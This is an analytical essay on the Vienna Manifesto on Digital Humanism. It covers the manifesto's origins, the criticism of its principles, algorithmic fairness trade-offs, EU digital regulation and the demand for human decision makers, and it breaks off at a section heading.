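# The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism: its principles and demands

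## How the manifesto came about and how it argues for its demands

The *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* is a two-page public statement about how digital technology is affecting people and societies and how they should respond. Thirty-two people, most of them academics, wrote it in the spring of 2019 after a workshop at TU Wien, Vienna's university of technology. They call their programme digital humanism. It aims to describe, analyse and above all influence how technology and people affect each other, for a better society that fully respects universal human rights.

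Six paragraphs of argument, the preamble, lead up to eleven bullet points headed "core principles". The German version has *Kernforderungen*, core demands, which fits them better, since nearly every one contains a "must", a "should" or a "need". The bullets carry no numbers. Counted in printed order, principles 1 to 4 deal with democracy and inclusion, privacy and free speech, the regulation of software, and technology monopolies. Principle 5 reserves for humans any decision that could affect human rights. Principles 6 to 11 concern the people who study and build technology: research across disciplines, the duties of universities, researchers and practitioners, and education from an early age up to engineering degrees. (The two English versions on TU Wien's site differ by one sentence in principle 2.)

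### From a workshop to a text

The idea began with the Vienna Science and Technology Fund, a research funder. In autumn 2018 the fund discussed digital humanism with the international advisory board of TU Wien's informatics faculty, according to *Akteure, Instrumente und Themen für eine Digital Humanism Initiative in Wien*, a study for the city government by Strassnig, Mayer and colleagues (2019). The board liked the idea immediately and proposed a workshop for the following spring. One board member, Moshe Vardi, a prominent computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, had been criticising the effects of digitalisation for years.

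The workshop took place on 4 and 5 April 2019, with money from the fund and from the city's department for economic affairs, labour and statistics. TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism* reports over 100 attendees from universities, government, industry and civil society. The twelve invited speakers' topics included internet law, platform economics, the future of work and mobile telephony in Africa. TU Wien's *Program overview of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism* lists a discussion of a "Vienna Declaration" in the last hour of the second day, led by Vardi and Hannes Werthner, the dean of the informatics faculty. Participants finished the text in an online discussion over the following weeks, and all twelve speakers appear among its authors. When so many people edit a text together in a few weeks, it tends to keep what everyone can accept, which may be why the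 manifesto doesn't define some of its broadest terms, especially "humanism".

Of the 32 listed authors, 14 worked in Austria, 13 elsewhere in Europe (Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Germany) and five in the United States. In *Principles of digital humanism* (2024), Erich Prem, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who takes part in the movement, gives the number of academic authors as 31. The printed list has one more name, and two of the people on it, Michael Stampfer and Michael Strassnig, were from the science fund, not a university.

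Stampfer and Strassnig also co-wrote the city study, which openly explains why Vienna was interested. The city wanted to become Europe's digital capital, but so did other cities, and the study notes that there was no demand anywhere for another peripheral Silicon Valley. Digital humanism gave Vienna a story that no other city was telling yet, though the study warned that this advantage would not last. It proposed a research programme, a publicity campaign, and curators with three-year contracts and €500,000 a year each to spend on experiments. *The Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna* (2020), a later chapter on the study, describes the aim as offering alternatives to "technocratic concepts of digitalisation".

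This explains some of the manifesto's local references but doesn't count against its arguments. The study cites the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the city between the wars, as part of what makes Vienna distinctive, and the manifesto's preamble presents the group as an intellectual ancestor.

### The diagnosis and the Berners-Lee quotation

The preamble opens with a quotation from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web: "The system is failing". It then lists harms, including the monopolisation of the web, extremist opinions and behaviour that social media "orchestrate", filter bubbles and echo chambers (online spaces where people meet only views like their own), the loss of privacy and the spread of surveillance. The manifesto concludes from these harms that technological innovation demands social innovation, which needs broad public engagement.

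Strassnig and colleagues trace the quotation to a *Guardian* interview of 15 November 2017. They also quote Berners-Lee's next sentence, in which he complained that the way advertising revenue works with clickbait was "not fulfilling the goal of helping humanity promote truth and democracy". The failing system he meant was therefore a way of paying for content. The manifesto applies the quotation more broadly. In the English text, the quotation "emphasizes" the whole list of harms, and in the German text, the founder of the web personally stresses each of them. Judging by the interview passage, that is a misattribution.

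Still, the manifesto does not misrepresent Berners-Lee's general outlook much. In his March 2017 open letter, *I invented the web. Here are three things we need to change*, Berners-Lee (2017) had already warned about people losing control of their personal data, mass surveillance that chills free speech, and misinformation spread for money or political gain. In March 2019, weeks before the workshop, he told the BBC that only global action could stop the web's "downward plunge to a dysfunctional future", as the Berkman Klein Center reported in *Tim Berners-Lee* (2019). He would probably have agreed with much of the list. But monopolisation, which comes first on the list and which principle 4 depends on, is a different complaint from clickbait and needs its own argument.

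The preamble offers no evidence for any of the harms, which is normal for a manifesto, and does not mention that researchers disagreed about some of them at the time. The bibliography of the city study, finished two months later, includes a 2017 article by Dubois and Blank titled "The echo chamber is overstated". According to the title of a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, also listed there, exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. If that is right, breaking open the bubbles might not help.

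### Co-evolution and the question of control

The third paragraph introduces the idea that the rest of the argument depends on, "the co-evolution of technology and humankind". Data, algorithms and computing power are changing institutions, economies, politics and how people deal with each other. This disruption both creates and threatens jobs, produces and destroys wealth, and improves and damages the natural environment. The English paragraph ends with the claim that shifting power structures "thereby" blur the human and the machine, but there is no explanation of how. The German text is clearer because it presents the blurring as a separate change, alongside the fading borders between private and public life and between the personal and the professional.

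All of that describes how technology affects people. Two paragraphs later, the manifesto turns to the other half of co-evolution, how people shape technology. It states that digital technologies "do not emerge from nowhere". People make choices in designing them, some deliberate and some not, so the technologies carry values, norms, economic interests and assumptions about how the world is or should be. Many of these choices stay hidden inside software. For example, a news feed that ranks stories by clicks has a judgement about what matters built into it, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

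The Vienna Manifesto concludes from this that people must shape technologies according to human values and needs. Its reasoning is that the technologies cause harm, that the harm comes partly from choices built into them, that people made those choices, and that people can therefore make better ones. The last step is the weak one, because thousands of people may have made those choices separately, and there may be no group that could now choose differently.

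Edward A. Lee, a Berkeley computer scientist and the manifesto's second listed author, disputes this step. In *Are We Losing Control?*, an essay on TU Wien's site, he calls the belief that technology results from deliberate, top-down design "digital creationism". After forty years of writing software, he has come to see engineers as agents of mutation in a Darwinian process. He argues that their tools, libraries and programming languages determine more of the result than their decisions do, and that the surrounding culture determines whether the product survives. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copy other boats, and a bad boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers perhaps did more than software engineers to shape Facebook. He answers the question in his title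 by saying that people cannot lose control they never had, and that they can only nudge the process.

This leads Lee to doubt several demands he had signed. Under principle 4, regulators should intervene against monopolies, but he thinks breaking them up could make matters worse by speeding up the mutations. Keeping a human in the loop may not help if the machine is already steering the human, which poses a problem for principle 5. He also finds it naive to suppose that ethical engineers would guarantee good outcomes. He still held this view in *Are We In Control?* (2024), where he argues that even if every deliberate design decision were ethical, this would give little assurance about the result.

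Buongiorno and Chiaramonte (2024), in *Do we really need a "Digital Humanism"?*, read Lee as a neoliberal deregulator and point out that this position conflicts with principle 3, which calls for effective laws. Lee's view does conflict with that principle, but the label is too strong. He wants incentives and penalties, tougher libel law and laws against hate speech, and he would regulate how people use technology as well as the firms that make it. But he rejects the expectation that a rule for producers will have the effect its drafters intended. His main evidence is that privacy laws have given people pop-ups and small print instead of privacy. This is suggestive, but bad drafting or weak enforcement would explain the result equally well.

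Prem agrees with Lee that people may lack full control over every aspect of technology, but argues that they still have some control. He compares this to farming and breeding animals, which people do without fully controlling the natural environment. He adds, following Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism, that talk of an unstoppable evolution helps large technology companies by drawing attention away from their intentions.

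Prem's logic is right, and Lee hardly disagrees, since he accepts that intervening at any point in the loop can change the outcome and that gentle nudges can turn even a supertanker. But the comparison with breeding is less reassuring than it looks, because a breeder owns the herd and decides which animals mate, and nobody has that control over a platform with users in every country. Lee begins his essay by asking who "we" are when we speak of control, and partial control does not answer that question. Prem himself sets two conditions, that the shaping is feasible and that people agree on where they want to go.

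The manifesto's conclusion differs between English and German. In English, people must shape technologies "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". Read literally, this requires one half of co-evolution to stop, which by the preamble's own account cannot happen. The German reads *anstatt nur zuzulassen*, "instead of only allowing", which means that technology goes on shaping people, but people do more than allow it. This softer wording appears in Werthner and colleagues' *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus* (2019) as the journal *Medienimpulse* printed it, slightly edited, in 2026. The German translation in the annex of the July 2019 city study already has the same words, so they were not a later retreat. The German wording is preferable because it agrees with the third paragraph and requires no more control than Prem's argument can support.

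### What kind of humanism

The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism asks that technology follow "human values", and its preamble explains these mostly by naming the intellectual traditions behind them. "The quest is for enlightenment and humanism", the authors write, and they present it as a response to automation. Machines have begun to take over cognitive work, and at many tasks they already surpass people in speed, precision and "even analytic deduction". The authors therefore call for joining humanist ideals to critical thinking about technological progress. They take critical rational reasoning and the habit of working across disciplines from the Vienna Circle. They explicitly state only one standard, respect for universal human rights.

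The term "digital humanism" was loosely defined when Vienna adopted it. Strassnig and colleagues found it in the work of the cultural historian Milad Doueihi, in a 2018 book on the ethics of artificial intelligence by Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld, and at the consulting firm Gartner, which used it in connection with software design. They saw the loose definition as an advantage, because a new initiative could still give the term its own meaning. They also admitted that a critical theoretical discussion of the term was missing, although philosophers such as Michel Foucault, Jacques Derrida and Luce Irigaray had long attacked humanism for its universalism. Much of that discussion appeared in 2024 in the *Journal of Responsible Technology*.

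Prem distinguishes four things that "humanism" might mean in this setting: the historical movement, with its search for what makes humans unique; Protagoras's principle that man is the measure of all things; *humanitas*, meaning kindness or care; and human rights. He thinks *humanitas* may suit digital humanism better than the search for a human essence, because it concerns how people fare in their dealings with machines rather than what sets the two apart.

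Several critics want a posthumanist version instead. They use "posthumanism" to mean the view that humans are not a separate and sovereign centre of the world, and that thinking about technology should not start by assuming they are. They do not mean a future in which machines replace people.

The mildest of these critics is Mark Coeckelbergh, who calls himself a "critical friend". In *What is digital humanism?* (2024) he identifies a "negative anthropology" in the movement, a habit of defining the human by contrast with the machine that goes back at least to Descartes. He wants a more critical, more posthumanist and more political version, though he cites the manifesto's opening quotation and its call for regulation as evidence that digital humanism is already political. His point about negative anthropology fits later writing better than it fits the 2019 manifesto. The preamble does not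 define the human, and its authors concede that machines can beat people at deduction. Prem, however, makes "Machines are not people" one of his five principles of digital humanism.

Giacomo Pezzano takes the idea of co-evolution further than the manifesto does. The preamble says digital technologies are "questioning our understanding of what it means to be human". *Are we done with (Wordy) manifestos?* (Pezzano, 2024) suggests that they may be changing what humans are, including human reason. Pezzano argues that the kind of reason humanists prize developed with the printed book and with the habits of abstraction, classification and criticism that reading and writing made possible. Simulations and software may foster different habits. He calls humanism "extroverted" if it focuses mainly on how to humanise technology, and he wants an "introverted" humanism that examines how technology is changing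 us.

If Pezzano is right, human values cannot be a fixed standard for shaping technology, because technology is changing those values. This seems a deeper problem than Lee's doubt that people have the means to steer technology, because it calls into question the goals they would steer it towards. Pezzano's argument is not entirely fair as a charge that the manifesto treats reason as unchanging, since the manifesto says of the disruption that "science and the humanities are not exempt". But the manifesto then relies on critical rational reasoning as though the disruption did not affect such reasoning. Prem comes close to conceding Pezzano's point. He writes that digital humanism is under pressure to give answers drawn from a human condition that existed before computers, and that it should move past them where it accepts co-evolution. Human rights offer a partial way out. People can revise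 them, but they do so in public and by argument, which is different from having their values change along with the software.

Adorni (2025) makes a related complaint in *Cyber Humanism in Education*, arguing that digital humanism separates people, as subjects to protect, from technologies, as objects to regulate. He says this often leads schools to focus defensively on plagiarism, bias and surveillance, and to leave largely unexamined how AI changes teaching and knowledge. He proposes treating AI systems as co-authors of knowledge, and teachers and learners as "algorithmic citizens" with a say in how institutions design and govern those systems. The manifesto's principles do mostly separate people and technologies in the way he describes. His charge of defensiveness is weaker, because the preamble asks for "human-centered innovation" as well as for limits on harm. His own proposal also relies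 on the separation, since he wants learners to keep "meaningful control over what one delegates to AI", and delegating requires a person who is distinct from the AI.

Buongiorno and Chiaramonte object to the assumptions that humanity is a single category with universal values and that humans rank above machines and, by implication, above the rest of the living world. Following the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, they hold that a technical object begins a "free adventure" once it leaves its maker, so people should now aim to coexist with it rather than control it. They also fear that talk of human values distracts from the carbon footprint of digital infrastructure. But they still want humans to supervise machines, so that nobody can avoid responsibility for what a machine does, a practical position close to principle 5.

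Digital humanists have answered the charge of Eurocentrism more than once. In the preface to the 2022 volume *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, its editors, including Lee and Prem, wrote that the movement has "no supremacy or colonial mission" and criticises colonial tendencies in today's technology. Prem replied more fully two years later, accepting that traditional humanism often treated the European white academic man as if he stood for all humans. In his account, digital humanism has to bring other cultures and feminist positions into the design of technology and protect the environment along with people, and it may sometimes have to limit a technology for cultural reasons. Because it has also criticised computer science for focusing too much on the individual user, he classes it as a "critical post-humanism".

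Prem's argument describes where the movement was heading better than it defends the manifesto, because most of the evidence dates from after 2019. Principle 1 of the manifesto calls for inclusion and for special efforts against inequality, but none of the eleven principles mentions the environment. The environment appears only in the preamble, once, in a list of things technology both improves and damages. The manifesto does not mention colonialism, although one of its authors, Mirjam de Bruijn of Leiden University, had spoken on "The Digital Empire and Ways of Mobile Telephony in Africa" at the workshop.

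## What it demands on democracy, privacy, regulation and monopolies

Principles 1 to 4 contain most of the manifesto's political content. Only principle 4 names anyone who has to act, so readers have to infer who the other three are addressed to.

### Democracy and inclusion

Principle 1 states that digital technologies "should be designed to promote democracy and inclusion". It calls for "special efforts" to overcome current inequalities and to use the technologies' "emancipatory potential" to make society more inclusive. The preamble adds the wider goal of a just and democratic society. The word "designed" suggests that engineers and their employers are responsible, but special efforts against inequality seem more like a job for governments.

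Principle 1 doesn't define its main terms. Democracy might mean fair elections or a say in how one's workplace runs. The inequalities might be gaps in internet access or in income, which call for different efforts. The principle also doesn't specify what emancipation is from. Prem suggests an answer when he writes that digital humanists seek liberation from the power of oligopolies and state surveillance. On that reading, principle 1 gets much of its content from principles 2 and 4.

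The plain-language version on TU Wien's site, a later rewording by the EU project EUDHIT, leaves out emancipation and says that technology should reduce existing gaps, not widen them, which is easier to test. A city that moves its benefit applications online could check whether fewer old or poor residents apply. This test works better for inclusion than for democracy. Prem sees threats to democracy both in software applications, where people spread fake news and bully each other, and in companies that grow dominant and use their power to influence political decisions. Better design may help with the software but can do little about the companies, because their political influence doesn't depend on how accessible their products are. Prem also observes that firms taking up digital humanism tend to reinterpret it as user-friendly interfaces and inclusivity, and have more trouble with calls to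 limit their power. Principle 1 makes that reinterpretation easy by putting democracy and inclusion in the same sentence.

### Privacy and free speech

Principle 2 calls privacy and freedom of speech "essential values for democracy" that should be "at the center of our activities". "Our" presumably refers to the authors and signatories.

In TU Wien's PDF of July 2019, a second sentence makes a demand based on these values, that "artifacts such as social media or online platforms need to be altered" to better protect free expression, the spread of information and privacy. This sentence is missing from the web text, both in the copy of TU Wien's page stored in April 2024 and in the July 2026 version. Neither version includes an explanation for the difference.

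Without the sentence, principle 2 in the web text requires supporters of the manifesto to care about two values but places no demands on Facebook or YouTube. Someone who signs after reading only the web page has therefore agreed to less than someone who has read the PDF. The 2026 German edition by Werthner and colleagues keeps the demand, and the plain-language version has its own form of it.

Even the longer text doesn't specify what to change or who should change it. Platforms could change how they rank posts, sell advertising, collect data or remove content, and a change that helps one of the goals may hurt another. Anonymity, for example, protects privacy and lets people speak without fear, but Prem recalls that this early ideal of the internet also became a factor in abusive trolling. The plain-language heading describes privacy and free speech as "non-negotiable" but gives no guidance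 for when they conflict. The text below it adds that platforms must support "high-quality information instead of manipulation and harassment", which requires someone to judge quality. The original uses the neutral phrase "dissemination of information" and doesn't assign that task to anyone.

Principle 2 values privacy because democracy needs it. Prem treats privacy as part of human dignity, and so doubts that people can sign it away for money. If a user willingly sells their browsing history and the sale doesn't harm democracy, Prem's reasoning gives grounds to object, but the reasoning in principle 2 does not. Millions of such sales may well harm democracy, though, so in practice the two views will often lead to the same policy.

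### Rules for software

Principle 3 demands "effective regulations, rules and laws, based on a broad public discourse". These should "ensure prediction accuracy, fairness and equality, accountability, and transparency" of software and algorithms. Legislators would presumably have to do this, though the text doesn't mention them. The reason for the demand comes from the preamble's claim that software hides choices about values. If it does, the public has an interest in checking them.

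The list reads as though a good enough law could deliver everything on it. But "fairness" alone covers aims that usually can't all be met, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved. She studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the tool, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants supported both findings, and she showed that they are connected by an equation:

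FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

The equation comes from simple counting. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool correctly rates 400 of them high risk. Those 400 are 80% of its high-risk ratings, so it wrongly rates another 100 people high risk. Since 500 people do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 20%. In group B the base rate is 20%, so 200 people reoffend. The tool correctly rates 160 of them high risk and wrongly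 rates another 40 people high risk. Since 800 people do not reoffend, the false positive rate is only 5%. The equation gives the same results: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B.

A person in group A who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly rated high risk as such a person in group B, even though the rating is equally reliable in both groups and nobody intended the difference. A law could require equal false positive rates, but meeting that requirement would make something else worse. If the tool rated more people in group B high risk until its false positive rate there also reached 20%, while still catching 160 reoffenders, it would wrongly rate 160 other people high risk. A high-risk rating in group B would then be right only half the time.

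*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same trade-off with different figures. Its two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a given score means the same probability in both. With the same cut-off for everyone, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and also brings the false negative rates close together. But people with the same score now get different treatment depending on their group. By Chouldechova's equation, the second group's positive predictive value also drops, from 68.5% to about 54%. It is hard to call this an improvement for the members of that group who are now wrongly rated.

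Perfect prediction would remove the conflict, since a tool that never errs has no false positives in any group, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes. When predictions are imperfect, accuracy can itself conflict with fairness. The same paper shows that making predictions less accurate can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate, so a developer might meet a fairness target by building a worse tool.

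People also disagree about whether false positive rates measure fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that they don't, but accepts that they can matter indirectly. If many people in a community are detained unnecessarily, the harm to each may grow with the total, which could justify a higher cut-off for that community. This seems right, and it means the proper measure depends on what people use the software for.

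Principle 3 would therefore need to require lawmakers to decide, for each kind of use, which errors matter most, which groups to compare, and how much accuracy to give up for equality. Statistics can't settle these choices. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive in this setting, and she stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept. The manifesto's "broad public discourse" could be the right place to make these choices, but the manifesto doesn't link it to them. Lawmakers would also have to reconcile principle 3 with principle 2, because checking error rates by ethnicity, for example, requires data on people's ethnicity.

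The 2026 German edition drops accuracy from the list, but the conflict remains because equal reliability and equal error rates are both forms of fairness. The later plain-language version calls for software that is "accurate enough for the tasks" it performs. This is an improvement because it sets a minimum and leaves room to weigh further accuracy against other aims.

### What counts as a monopoly

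The Vienna Manifesto first names who should act in principle 4. Regulators "need to intervene with tech monopolies" and restore competition, because monopolies "concentrate market power and stifle innovation". Governments "should not leave all decisions to ...". The manifesto gives only economic reasons here. It does not argue that dominant platforms also threaten democracy and free speech, so readers have to make that connection with principles 1 and 2 themselves.

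The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism doesn't define a monopoly, name any or specify a remedy. "Intervene" could mean fining a company, blocking its takeovers, making it open its services to rivals or splitting it up. The 2026 German edition also changes the complaint from monopolies concentrating market power to exploiting it (*ausnutzen*). EU competition law makes a similar distinction, allowing a company to hold a dominant position but not to abuse it.

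The plain-language version makes the strongest demand on monopolies, in the heading "Break up unhealthy tech monopolies". The paragraph under that heading is milder and says only that regulators should be "ready to act against such monopolies". The original does not call for breakups, and Lee doubts that they would help.

"Monopoly" may not be the right word for the large internet companies. Prem reports that Staab proposed in 2019 treating them as owners of markets. Amazon and Apple run marketplaces where other firms sell. The owner can decide who gets in, what sellers pay to take part, what information they receive and what service they get, and it takes a commission. Staab calls this "neo-mercantilism".

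If he is right, restoring competition might not address the problem. App developers already compete inside Apple's store, and more competition among them would leave Apple's control unchanged. Regulators would need to limit the rules that the owner can set or help rival marketplaces grow. Breaking up a platform might not have a lasting effect either. Prem explains that a service with network effects becomes more valuable as more people use it, so users tend to gather on the largest one, and one of the pieces could become dominant again. He doubts that traditional monopoly law is sufficient and lists alternatives as a topic for research.

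Christian Fuchs, a media scholar at Paderborn University, makes a more radical objection. *What Is Digital Humanism?* (Fuchs, 2022) introduced his version of the idea, Radical Digital Humanism, which draws on Karl Marx's concept of alienation, the condition of people who produce things and social relations that they do not control. *Klaus Fuchs-Kittowskis Radikaler Digitaler Humanismus* (Fuchs, 2026) cites the Vienna Manifesto as one of several works that use the term "digital humanism", but Fuchs has a different aim. He wants to extend democracy from politics to the economy, with collective self-management and, eventually, democratic socialism. In his account, capitalism depends on accumulation, which in the extreme case leads to monopoly. If so, restoring competition would restart the process that produced the monopolies. His website, *Critical Studies of Communication, Digital Media &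 Society*, also lists a 2026 essay titled *Why We Need a Public Service Internet, not the Defunding of Public Service Media*.

The manifesto calls for markets that work, but would keep some decisions out of them. Fuchs explains better than the manifesto does why concentration might keep returning, though network effects could explain much of it without a theory of capitalism as a whole. His remedy would also have to satisfy principle 2. If a public body ran the main social network, users would need protection from that body's surveillance and censorship, just as they now need protection from companies. Prem describes digital humanism as often liberal or social democratic, at times conservative and "occasionally mildly Marxist". A text meant for people with such varied politics probably could not have demanded much more than that regulators "intervene".

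### From principles to positions

The Digital Humanism Initiative, the network that grew out of the 2019 workshop, made more specific demands once there were laws to support. In late 2023 the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The initiative's *Public Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) backed the version that the European Commission had proposed and the European Parliament supported. Its signatories warned that some member states wanted to make the rules for foundation models, the large AI models on which other applications depend, unenforceable. They argued that this would leave only self-regulation by a few powerful companies, and that self-regulation had already failed with social media.

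When negotiators reached a deal in December, the initiative called it a success and gave civil society some of the credit. Early in 2024, after the text leaked, it criticised the rules on real-time remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, which an independent administrative authority could approve without a judge. The initiative accepted the law anyway, quoting Benjamin Franklin's remark that he consented to the US Constitution "because I expect no better". The statement applies the word "effective" in principle 3, since it focuses on whether anyone can enforce the rules. It does not discuss the choice between measures of fairness.

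*An Open Letter on the Urgent Need to Regulate Digital Technologies* followed in February 2025, a date given in the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Written response to our petition by the European Commission*. By then the initiative was defending three laws against what it saw as political and corporate threats. Besides the AI Act, these were the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how platforms handle content and users' complaints, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). As Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Markets Act*, describes it, the DMA sets binding rules of conduct in advance for a small number of very large technology companies. The letter makes three demands:

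- The EU should fully enforce the DSA and DMA and press ahead with the AI Act towards full implementation in 2026.
- It should work with other countries and international organisations on common standards.
- It should carry out the Letta and Draghi reports, two 2024 plans for closer European integration and more investment, as a precondition for digital sovereignty.

The first demand gives principles 2, 3 and 4 a concrete legal form. It also suggests how the initiative understands principle 4, because the letter praises EU law for protecting people from "monopolistic power abuses" but does not ask for monopolies to be broken up. The third demand is new. The letter treats Europe's own technological strength as a condition for regulating well, while the manifesto addresses people "all around the globe".

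The initiative counts 409 signatories on its page *Digital Humanism presented the Open Letter on Wednesday 16 July 2025* (2025), although the list includes a few duplicates and an entry reading "test test". The signatories include Werthner, Nida-Rümelin and Coeckelbergh, the movement's "critical friend". Lee also signed, despite his doubts about rules for producers.

Prem presented the letter as a petition to the European Parliament's petitions committee on 16 July 2025. According to the initiative, all political groups on the committee supported it. The Commission gave a friendly reply in the European Parliament's *Notice to Members* (2025). It insisted that enforcement was independent of trade talks, including those with the United States, and reported 14 open proceedings under the DSA. It also explained that the DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws but gives users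 ways to challenge the removal of posts and the suspension of accounts. Principle 2 leaves open how to alter platforms without telling people what they may say, and this approach is one answer. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *In Defense of Dignity and Independence* (2025) is sharper in tone. It calls US objections about free speech false and argues that the real complaint is that EU law limits the power of American companies.

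By late 2026 the EU was enforcing these laws while under pressure to loosen them. It had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own search results and restricting developers on its app store, according to Stanciuc's *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (2026). Both are practices of a market owner in Staab's sense. Before the Google fine, direct competitors of the big platforms had argued that penalties were too low to deter infringements, according to Agence Europe's *Direct competitors of digital giants criticise European Commission’s poor implementation of DMA*. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament in May that it had opened DSA proceedings against TikTok, Instagram and Facebook as part of its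 work to protect minors. The AI Act's first bans have applied since February 2025. But the Commission has also proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, which the Digital Humanism Initiative's *News, Events, and Highlights* associates with postponing the AI Act and weakening the EU's data protection law. The human rights group WITNESS joined 127 other organisations in asking the Commission to stop the package.

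## What it demands on human decisions

Principle 5 is the manifesto's strictest rule and has no exceptions. Humans must continue to make any decision that could affect individual or collective human rights, and they must be responsible and accountable for what they decide. Automated decision-making systems, meaning software that makes a decision about a person or produces a score used to make one, should "only support" human decisions and not replace them.

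The demands depend on each other. It is fair to hold someone accountable for a decision only if they had the time, information and authority to decide differently. If the software in practice makes the decision, an "accountable" clerk just takes the blame for its mistakes. The 2026 German edition by Werthner and colleagues goes further by making decision makers *verantwortlich und haftbar*, responsible and liable. A caseworker who wrongly overrides a score has to justify doing so, while one who follows it can point to the computer. Liability might therefore encourage caseworkers to defer to the software unless the organisation that chose it is also liable.

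### How much the rule covers

Human rights include privacy, free expression, education, work and social security, so almost any decision about people could affect one. For example, a platform that deletes a post limits someone's freedom of expression. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 367 platforms reported 3.8 billion decisions in the six months to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day. Of these, 43%, or about nine million a day, were fully automated.

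Many of these have little to do with speech. Two of the three most common violations concern unsafe products and consumer information, and the private dashboard *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* shows Google Shopping removing hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Spending one minute on each fully automated decision would take about 19,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week, which would be very expensive but possible. No staff could do the earlier step, in which software checks an enormous number of uploads to find the posts it restricts. Leaving a post up can also affect someone's rights, such as those of a person it threatens.

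A defender of principle 5 could argue that the word "continue" limits it to decisions people were already making in 2019. Humans never reviewed every post, so the rule would not require them to start. This reading makes the rule workable, but it exempts some of the largest uses of automation. The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically, whereas principle 5 requires a human from the start. If someone complains, the Act requires qualified staff to supervise the handling of the complaint and bars platforms from deciding it by automated means alone.

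The plain-language version on TU Wien's site narrows the rule to decisions that can "seriously affect" human rights, with policing, welfare, hiring and healthcare as examples. Such decisions must not be "left entirely to machines". The narrower scope is an improvement, since it removes trivial cases and makes the rule easier to follow, but the word "entirely" weakens the rule too much. A bank that has a clerk click "confirm" on 400 automated loan refusals a day has not left them entirely to a machine, but the clerk doesn't really make those decisions.

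The plain-language text then returns to the stricter standard, that automated systems should only provide support. It therefore contains two standards, and an organisation that wants to save money will prefer the easier one. Prem uses similar wording when he summarises principle 5 as a call for computer-supported decisions instead of "entirely machine-made decisions whenever people are affected".

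### What EU law requires

The word "entirely" resembles "solely" in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On a narrow reading, an organisation could avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process.

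The EU Court of Justice rejected that reading in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the score to banks, which decide whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The EU court held that if a lender's action depends heavily on a score, calculating the score is already an automated decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, quotes this reasoning at length in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023).

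It also gave the practical reason that the applicant might otherwise get no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA could reply that it had not made the decision, and the bank, which had, would not normally know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This means the word "support" in principle 5 can be tested by checking whether the human ever departs from the machine's answer. But the ruling doesn't ban such scores outright. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to state one's view and to contest the decision. Even after SCHUFA, principle 5 is stricter than Article 22, because it doesn't let consent or a statute replace the human decision maker. It also covers collective rights, while Article 22 protects the individual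 affected by a decision.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, disregarding or reversing their output, and stopping them. Overseers must also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. But someone who watches a system process applications and can halt it is overseeing it even though the system still makes each decision. Article 14 comes closest to principle 5 in its rule for remote biometric identification, which generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

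Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission presented its Digital Omnibus package, according to a newsletter from Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). In it, the Commission proposed postponing Article 14 to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

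### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

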